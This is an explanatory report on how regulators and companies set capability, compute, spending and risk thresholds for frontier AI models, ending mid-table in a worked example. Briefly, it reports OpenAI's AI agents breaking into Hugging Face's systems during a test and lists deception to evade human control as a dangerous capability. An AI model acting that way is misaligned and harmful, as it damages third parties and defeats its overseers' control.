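# How regulators can set capability thresholds for AI models

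## What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an artificial intelligence (AI) model becomes subject to extra duties or safeguards. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has one for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it can give people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. OpenAI has committed not to release such a model until it has strong safeguards in place. The threshold's wording appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve company policies by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

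Companies wrote most of the capability thresholds in use at the end of 2026. Legislators have mostly chosen thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easier to measure than capability but a poorer guide to danger.

A model here is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts by training the program on text and other data. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so the models that qualify change as newer ones are released. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for governing such models, used the term a little differently, for highly capable models that could turn out to be dangerous. The word "could" was deliberate, because many of the proposed rules would apply before anyone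 knew what a given model was able to do.

A capability is something a model can do, even if it usually doesn't. A model that could write working attack code but refuses every request for it still has that capability, and the refusal is a safeguard. Other safeguards include monitoring users, restricting access and protecting the weights against theft. The distinction matters because safeguards can fail. Users find ways around refusals, and a thief who copies the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

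Release conditions describe who can use a model and how. A developer may keep a model for its own staff, open it to vetted customers, offer it to the public through its servers, or publish the weights for anyone to download. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats these conditions as a multiplier on harm. Public access through the developer's servers has a multiplier of 1. Restricted access has a lower multiplier, and downloadable weights can have a higher one because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its protections.

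### Compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) groups company and government thresholds by the quantity each refers to.

A compute threshold is a limit set on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act, for example, classes general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk and puts heavier duties on their providers. Developers can work out the figure early, often before training starts. But compute is only an indirect measure of risk. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk, but neither tendency is reliable.

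A capability threshold removes one of those steps. OpenAI's threshold for biology and chemistry is based on what a model enables a person to do, which testers can at least try to determine.

A risk threshold sets how much harm, at what probability, is too much. Aviation has long had such thresholds. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues sketched a threshold under which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They left X and Y blank and found no sign that any AI company had filled them in.

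Risk is what everyone cares about, but it is hard to regulate directly because nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model well. An aviation regulator has decades of data and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, points out that AI has little such historical data and may fail in unprecedented ways. The Forum's members have an interest in thresholds that are acceptable to them, but independent researchers agree with them on this point.

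Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and capability as the main trigger for safeguards. Risk thresholds help set the capability thresholds. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then builds a risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm. It then looks for the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and that level becomes the capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues want the risk estimate to inform this choice but not settle it, because the estimate may be badly wrong.

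The labels companies use can be misleading. OpenAI's first framework used the term "risk thresholds" but defined them by what models could do, without giving a likelihood or severity of harm, so Koessler and colleagues count them as capability thresholds. Other companies combine different kinds of threshold. Meta, for example, starts from catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent and assesses whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause one.

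### What follows when a model crosses the line

Two thresholds with identical wording can have very different consequences, depending on what the developer must do next.

The mildest consequence of crossing a threshold is more scrutiny. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for a classified process of measuring models' cyber capabilities to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, developers can then give the government access to those models 30 days before releasing them to the public. The scheme is voluntary, and Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) calls the whole order "light-touch". Regulators can set this sort of threshold low, because catching a harmless model leads only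 to some unnecessary testing.

Setting a threshold too high or too low does more harm when the threshold triggers safeguards. OpenAI has two capability levels in each field it tracks. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarizes "High" capability as capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as capability that could introduce unprecedented new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, because a model that can break into well-protected systems is a hazard inside the company's own network.

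Some thresholds forbid development or release. Nearly all of these apply only until the developer's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's Astra model is the clearest case so far. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity, and that it was pausing internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It had delayed parts of development and release while it strengthened its protections, and it now judged them sufficient for release, with the most advanced cyber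 functions available at first only to a group of testers.

OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks that summer because of an incident rather than a threshold. During a test, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

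The Astra case supports the claim that a company's threshold can change what the company does, even somewhat to its own disadvantage. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, decided that Astra had crossed it, and judged the safeguards adequate. A conditional ban like this is weak if the company is too lenient in judging whether the conditions for lifting it have been met.

A company can also withdraw such a ban. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, published the first policy of this type. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.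 A later revision states explicitly that Anthropic may still pause when the policy does not require it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that in November 2026 the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. A company can pause without being required to, but outsiders can hold it to a pause only if its policy requires one.

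### Why no capability has a fixed danger

All of these thresholds rest on a guess about how a capability turns into harm. For deliberate misuse, Anterola and colleagues break the guess into parts:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Expected harm is an average. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected harm is $10 million a year. A threshold concerns the difference between expected harm with the model and without it.

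A capability can raise any of the three terms. A model that automates tedious work reduces the effort an attempt takes, so more people try. One that corrects a novice's mistakes raises the chance of success. One that finds a flaw in very widely used software may raise the harm each success does. But the terms also depend on things no test of the model can measure. Policing and the number of people who want to do harm affect the number of attempts. Software updates and checks on buyers of dangerous materials affect the chance of success. Backups and hospital capacity affect the damage. Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk because risk also depends on the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors, and on how prepared society is.

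A thought experiment shows how much a society's preparedness can matter. Suppose a company releases the same model at the same time and under the same conditions in two societies of equal size and wealth, where equal numbers of criminals attack hospital computer systems. In the prepared society, hospitals update their software quickly and keep backups offline, so few attacks succeed and the affected hospitals recover in about a day. In the unprepared society, hospitals do neither. Suppose the model doubles both the number of attempted attacks and the chance that each succeeds in both societies (these figures are invented).

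| | Prepared, without model | Prepared, with model | Unprepared, without model | Unprepared, with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $1 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $40 million | $500 million | $2 billion |

The model quadruples the harm in both societies, but this adds $30 million a year in the prepared society and $1.5 billion in the unprepared one. If each had decided to tolerate up to $100 million a year of added harm, only the prepared society could allow the release, even though the model's test scores would be the same in both.

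The unprepared society could demand stronger safeguards on the model or repair its own defences. Offline backups would cut the harm per success to $1 million and the added harm to $150 million. That is still too much, so the society would also need better software maintenance.

Letting each society set its own threshold works badly for attacks that cross borders. Blocking the model in the unprepared society doesn't stop attackers who use it elsewhere, so the danger of a worldwide release depends on the defences of everyone those attackers can reach. In the example, 98% of the added harm falls on the unprepared society, wherever the attackers live.

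The example also assumes that the model doubles the same two terms everywhere, which makes some defences look stronger than they are. A society may suffer few attacks only because few people know how to carry them out. If a model supplies that knowledge, attempts may rise tenfold instead of doubling. Offline backups do not lose their value in this way. Defenders can also use the model. Anderljung and colleagues noted that AI which finds software flaws could help defence more than attack, provided that defenders find and repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

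The cyber thresholds collected by Anterola and colleagues show that companies handle this dependence in different ways. A model crosses Google DeepMind's threshold only when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". That definition depends on society as well as the model, so it is closer to the harm that matters but harder to test. OpenAI's High threshold describes what the model can do, so a model could meet it without yet meeting Google DeepMind's. Even so, one version of OpenAI's test is whether the model can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and what counts as reasonably hardened will change as organisations get better at protecting themselves.

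Ignoring these other terms can make a threshold too restrictive as well as too lax. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies tended to consider whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and gave less thought to how likely that was. They warned that this can make thresholds too restrictive, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may strengthen its defences.

The relation suits only cases in which people attempt something and succeed or fail. Anterola and colleagues do not apply it to models that speed up AI research, where no single route leads to harm. For those models, they use the pace of AI progress instead. An average also treats one enormous disaster as equal to a long run of small losses with the same total, which a regulator may reasonably refuse to do.

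### From a proposal to company policy

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues gave examples of capabilities that might be dangerous enough to regulate: letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. They admitted it was "not clear where the line" should be drawn and that their definition was not precise enough for regulation. They suggested starting with models trained with a very large amount of compute. They also argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough.

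Even so, self-regulation came first. METR proposed company safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic's took effect on 19 September that year. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published a Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), these were the only three detailed policies published before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

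The practice spread at Seoul, where sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and China's Zhipu, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how they had chosen them, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and companies could base their thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the setting in which people would use the model, or some combination.

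By December 2025 four more companies had joined, and METR counted twelve published policies. Nine contained capability thresholds (all except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA). Nine set conditions for halting release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six companies had all three elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. METR counted only what the documents contained, which doesn't show whether the thresholds were set at sensible levels or whether companies kept to them. The count also predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

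The law mostly deals with capability thresholds indirectly. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use training compute to decide which models they cover, at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP respectively. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Neither SB 53 nor the code sets the capability levels, which are left to the companies. Under the US executive order of June 2026, the government is to decide what level of capability calls for notice. But the tests are classified, so outsiders will find it hard to argue that the threshold is in the wrong place.

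## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

A law that lets companies set their own capability thresholds still has to specify which companies and models it covers. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois use training compute for this, but the compute threshold has a different legal role in the EU than in the three states.

### What the laws measure

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Testing for these is difficult, so under Article 51 the law presumes that a model has them once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure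 (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

The Act has remedies for models that the presumption wrongly includes and for those it wrongly excludes. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that this means showing the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

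The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the factors the Commission should consider: the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The provider can ask for a reassessment starting six months after the designation.

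The American laws have no such remedies. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Most of the law's requirements apply only if the model's developer is also a "large frontier developer", meaning one with gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding year, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank.

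The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same two cutoffs. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish basic facts about a new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must publish a safety framework that explains their capability thresholds, summarize their risk assessments and hire an independent auditor every year. The fines for breaking these rules, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, also apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must therefore report incidents but faces no such fine if it fails to.

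New York's RAISE Act originally had a wider scope. Besides the 10^26 compute threshold, it had a cost threshold of about $100 million and covered some smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced this with California's language. A law firm's note, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes California, New York and Illinois as sharing a common template.

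| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue line for most duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Developer can rebut coverage | Yes | No | No | No |
| Regulator can add a model below the compute line | Yes | No | No | No |
| Main duties start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration January 2027, framework and audits January 2028 |

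Both politics and technical judgement shaped these thresholds. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53's sponsors responded to the bill's opponents by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold and dropping a plan for independent audits. Illinois has since brought in independent audits.

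### Whether compute tracks capability

The case for compute thresholds assumes that compute tracks capability, that developers know early how much compute a model uses, that outsiders can check the amount, and that a compute threshold spares small developers. It depends most on the first assumption.

The case for using training compute as a stand-in for capability rests on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the compute used in training and a model's loss, the amount of error in its predictions. Loss falls smoothly as compute rises, and capabilities improve too, but less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives arithmetic as an example. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers reply that such jumps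 come from marking answers right or wrong, and that a finer measure would show steady progress. They may be right, but the coarse measure is often the one that matters to a regulator, because an attack program that almost works is harmless.

Later training further weakens the link between compute and capability. Most of the compute traditionally went into pre-training, the long first run on a huge body of data. Developers then improve the model through fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise capability as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Yet fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest general-purpose case they knew of. Two models with nearly the same total compute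 can therefore differ in ability as much as if one had used several times the compute of the other.

### Three years of better algorithms

Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take one twenty-seventh of that in three years, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

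The difference is easier to picture in chips. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 4,000 chips running for 13 weeks. Three years later, about 150 of the same chips could do the job in the same time. (Real training runs do not reach the rated speed, so both numbers are too low, but the ratio holds.)

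A threshold fixed at 10^25 FLOP would not account for these savings. If they apply equally at every scale, a developer could stay just under the threshold in the third year with a model as capable as one that would have taken 27 times as much compute (2.7 × 10^26 FLOP) at the start.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimates that better algorithms for image classification and language models add the equivalent of a doubling of compute every nine months. This is about 2.5-fold a year, a little slower than threefold, or 16-fold over three years, which lowers the requirement to 6.3 × 10^23 operations instead. The underlying research is several years old, and the rate may have changed. The falling price of using a finished model can't replace a newer estimate, because that price also depends on chip costs, competition between companies and how efficiently they run their models,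 none of which changes how many operations it takes to train one.

### Distillation, reasoning and biology

Heim and Koessler argue that a training compute threshold is hard to evade because a developer who uses less compute generally gets a less capable and less risky model. They consider better algorithms to be gradual progress rather than evasion.

Distillation is a harder case for compute thresholds. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. The large model's training compute was still necessary, but it may not count towards the small model's total. Suppose one company uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, and another uses 10^24 to train a small one on its answers. The Illinois definition counts the original training run and later modifications to an existing model.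 On a plain reading, the small model is a new model and the large one's compute does not count towards it, which leaves it a hundredfold below the threshold. European law goes a little further. Recital 111 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage, includes compute used to generate synthetic data, so the compute used to produce the large model's answers may count. That is usually much less than the compute used to train the large model. New York's original bill explicitly covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that provision.

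Inference compute, which a model uses when it runs, is a separate problem. Reasoning models usually do better on hard problems when they can work for longer before answering. If two models each took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but one answers at once and the other can spend an hour on a problem, the second may be far more useful to an attacker, even though both fall on the same side of every threshold in the table. Caputo (2025) attributes this problem to an assumption behind both the EU's threshold and US chip export controls, that scaling up compute and data is the main source of new capability. He accepts that this assumption held in the "pretraining paradigm" of the preceding years, which also made the field relatively transparent and predictable for regulators. Training compute becomes a less reliable indicator of capability as more progress comes from other sources.

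Compute thresholds can also miss narrow biological models, because a model trained on DNA or protein sequences may need far less training compute than a general chatbot to help design something dangerous. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. The current state laws have no such threshold, and lowering their existing ones would not cover these models, because the laws apply only to foundation models, which they define as producing general output and adapting to a wide range of tasks. The EU's rules for systemic risk are likewise limited to general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler concede that some low-compute models could pose significant risks and leave them partly to other regulation,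 which is reasonable only where that regulation exists.

### Early, checkable and easy on small firms

The remaining premises are about convenience, and they hold up better.

A developer knows a model's training compute early because the model's size, the amount of data and the number of chips are all in the budget, whereas capability tests can't be run until there is a model. This is a large advantage for any duty that should begin before training ends, such as protecting the weights from theft. The EU relies on this early knowledge by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will.

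The advantage shrinks when a law also counts later training, as the EU and the three states do. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in pre-training can cross the states' threshold months later through a series of updates. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They thought later training used too little compute to matter, and they pointed out that developers fine-tune the same model many times and that other companies often fine-tune it too. But they wrote in 2024, and companies have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) instead recommends that developers count all the compute they use in making a model, because a narrow definition would let them leave out essential work. Counting all of it is harder, but it now looks like the better rule, because companies would have a reason to move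 work into any stage of training that the law ignored.

Regulators can check a developer's compute use against records the developer doesn't control. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and can confirm the total without revealing how the model works. This makes compute easier to verify than a company's own report that its model did poorly on a test. The check is weaker when the developer owns its chips. There is also no standard method of counting compute, though Heim and Koessler think the details hardly matter when the compute in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. A 30% error makes little difference to a model at ten times the limit, but it could change whether a model just below the limit is covered. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more sceptical, and finds that the EU Act and the Biden order both contain technical assumptions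 that nobody has verified.

Compute thresholds spare small developers because large training runs are expensive, but this protection weakens as chips get cheaper. No model on the market had passed 10^26 when the Biden order adopted the figure in 2023. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. Maldonado cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The states' revenue threshold protects small companies more directly, but it measures sales rather than resources. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no product would not count as a large frontier developer in Illinois, even if it trained the most capable model in the world.

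### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler answer most of these objections by using compute only as a first filter ahead of capability tests, as Koessler and colleagues also recommend. A regulator can't use capability as the first filter, because it would have to test every model to decide which ones to test. Heim and Koessler would also allow some precautions to start at the compute threshold, provided that a developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

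The reply is a good answer to the complaint that compute lines catch harmless models. A harmless model that crosses the line goes through some testing and paperwork, and the tests then clear it. Maldonado calls this burden a "compliance tax", but it is modest as long as the duties consist mostly of disclosure. In *Regulating the Frontier*, an American Enterprise Institute report on the three state laws, Bailey (2026) considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, similarly describes the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. Disclosure from a few companies that turn out to pose little risk still adds to that evidence.

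Using compute only as a first filter, followed by testing, does very little to answer the complaint that compute thresholds miss dangerous models, because testing can correct the filter only for models that reach the testing stage. If a distilled model stays below the threshold, no law requires anyone to find out what it can do. The first filter should therefore be set low, but the states have set theirs at ten times the EU's. They also have no equivalent of the EU's Annex XIII, under which a regulator can add a model that the filter missed. The EU's arrangement is closer to what Heim and Koessler describe, though it depends on the Commission noticing a dangerous small model.

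### Lines that move with the frontier

Regulators can keep a compute threshold from becoming outdated by defining the regulated models relative to the most advanced ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes two meanings of "frontier AI": models at or beyond the current cutting edge, and models above a certain level of riskiness. Because the cutting edge moves as the field advances, a fixed level of riskiness will eventually include models far behind it.

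In the worked example, the two diverge quickly. It assumes that the largest training run also uses 10^25 FLOP today and that this amount grows fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler report.

| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line that follows a fixed ability | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Line that follows the largest run | 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^26 |

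After three years the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 1,700. People who agree that the EU's figure is out of date can therefore disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. Heim and Koessler list reasons for moving a threshold either way. Regulators might raise it if the models above it turn out to pose little risk, or if it starts to burden many developers who have few resources.

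The AI Act mixes the two approaches. Its definition of high-impact capabilities moves with the most advanced models, while the presumption stays at 10^25 until the Commission amends it. As the frontier advances, more providers with models above 10^25 can argue that those models are well behind the frontier. The US government's voluntary scheme of August 2026 also appears to compare models with the most advanced ones. The text is not public, but the Center for American Progress, a policy institute, describes the covered models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If "today's" means August 2026, the standard is fixed and will cover more models every year, but if it means the day on which someone applies the standard, the standard moves with the frontier.

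Maldonado wants American law to use a moving threshold, one that rises as other models improve. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would write a definition based on capability and update it regularly. This would keep the number of regulated models small, but it would also tend to release models from regulation merely because better ones had appeared. A model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen is no less dangerous after a rival releases a better one. A moving threshold suits dangers that nobody has identified yet, since those will probably appear first in the most capable models. For a danger that regulators can already describe, a threshold at a fixed level of ability makes more sense. A company also cannot be sure whether its model meets a moving threshold without knowing what its rivals' models can do, including ones they have not released.

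### Lines drawn around companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models rather than individual models. The trigger could be a company's yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute. They compare this to finance and insurance, where American regulators supervise whole firms because risky products change quickly. They expect any trigger based on a model's characteristics to go out of date soon, and expect that even a regulator with the power to update it will find it difficult to do so.

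Several of the problems with compute become less serious when thresholds are based on a developer's spending. If a large developer distils a model, spends heavily on inference or keeps its best system for internal use, the rules still apply to it. Auditors can check spending from company accounts. But a small firm that distils someone else's model, or fine-tunes a downloaded one, remains outside the rules, as it does under a compute threshold. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, prefers compute thresholds for now, alongside other measures. It says a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with the risk or benefit at stake. Spending does well on the first three criteria, but a regulator can't tell from a company's budget which of its models is dangerous, and would still need capability thresholds to decide which ones require safeguards.

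Legislators have started to experiment with thresholds based on a company's spending. A Michigan bill has no compute threshold and covers any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation. California's SB 27, introduced in December 2026, applies to developers that have both spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). The bill would limit the share of a company's compute that can go to frontier research, and make the company wait before using a new model to automate that research. These duties are far heavier than publishing a framework, and they would apply to very few companies. The bill's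 compute threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, but its spending threshold is the main limit on which companies are covered, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on frontier research would find it hard to stay under 10^25 FLOP for long.

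## How much risk is acceptable

Regulators can use compute and spending to decide which developers to examine, but not how much risk to allow. Every capability threshold allows some risk, because people can misuse a model that falls just short of it. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company whose model release raises by 0.01% the risk that a malicious actor will acquire a biological weapon. The company has accepted that increase, even if nobody there calculated it.

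In established risk management, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable during planning, before it identifies or analyses particular risks (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). AI companies have mostly started from capabilities and have not stated how much risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because readers could only infer the tolerance from its capability thresholds. It recommended stating a maximum for each kind of risk, ideally as a probability and a severity.

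### The terms of the choice

A limit on risk needs to specify both the severity of a harm, measured in deaths, injuries or money, and its probability within a stated period, because people will accept a higher chance of a smaller harm. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a society that might accept an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm, but reject a 95% chance of the lesser harm and a 5% chance of the serious one.

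The period and area over which risk is measured both matter. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would suit a company's business cycle, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so a one-year period could exclude that risk. American nuclear regulators look at people within 1 mile of a plant for some purposes and within 50 miles for others, but an AI model available worldwide has no such boundary.

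Individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies, while societal risk is the chance that a single event kills a group of people. A chemical plant that exposes each neighbour to the same small chance of death poses the same individual risk beside a village as beside a city, but a far greater societal risk beside the city.

Absolute risk is the total from all sources, and added risk (or marginal risk) is the part that a model contributes. Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the added risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. They would measure it in deaths or percentage points rather than as a proportion, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The baseline for added risk is less clear. If each company counts the models it expects from its competitors as part of the existing danger,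 they can all behave recklessly and blame each other.

### Figures from aviation and nuclear power

The American aviation limit for a failure that prevents safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. For a fleet of one aircraft type that flies 10 million hours a year in total, that works out to about one such failure a century.

British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between such limits, many industries require operators to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, so a measure may be compulsory even if it costs slightly more than the harm it prevents. Unlike a single threshold, this rule gives a company a reason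 to keep reducing the risk once its model is within the limit. Critics call the rule vague and say it discourages innovation.

A limit also depends on how many dangers it covers. American space launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. A combined limit of 100 in a million, roughly their sum, later replaced them. AI raises the same issue on a larger scale because society accepts risk from all AI companies collectively, as Caputo and colleagues point out. If a regulator would tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that any of the 100 frontier models in use causes a catastrophe, each model can contribute only about 1 in a million on average.

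AI regulators can't simply copy a number from these precedents. Many regulators use the same limit for individual risk, 1 in a million per year. But for an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability in one survey ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and the country. Most regulators seem to have borrowed their limits from other industries, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits. Maritime regulators did, using company revenue to measure the benefits. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a scientific discovery may be worth far more to the public than to the company whose model helped make it.

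AI regulators also lack the kind of failure data used to set the aviation limit. Nuclear regulators had few serious accidents to count either, so the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a reactor disaster down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined them (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). This method works when engineers can list the ways a machine might fail and observe how often its parts fail. Nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose model that millions of people use for different things, and attackers, unlike machine parts, change their methods when defenders block them.

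### Ten deaths a year, in two ways

Even a perfect estimate of expected harm would leave part of the choice open. Suppose two models are available in a country of 50 million people. One gives bad medical advice that causes ten separate deaths every year. The other creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a terrorist attack that would kill 100,000 people. (These figures are invented.)

| | Bad medical advice | Terrorist attack |
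|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 10 |
| Average risk to each resident per year | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 5 million |
| Deaths in a single event | 1 | 100,000 |
| Likely deaths over a century | About 1,000 | None (99% likely) |

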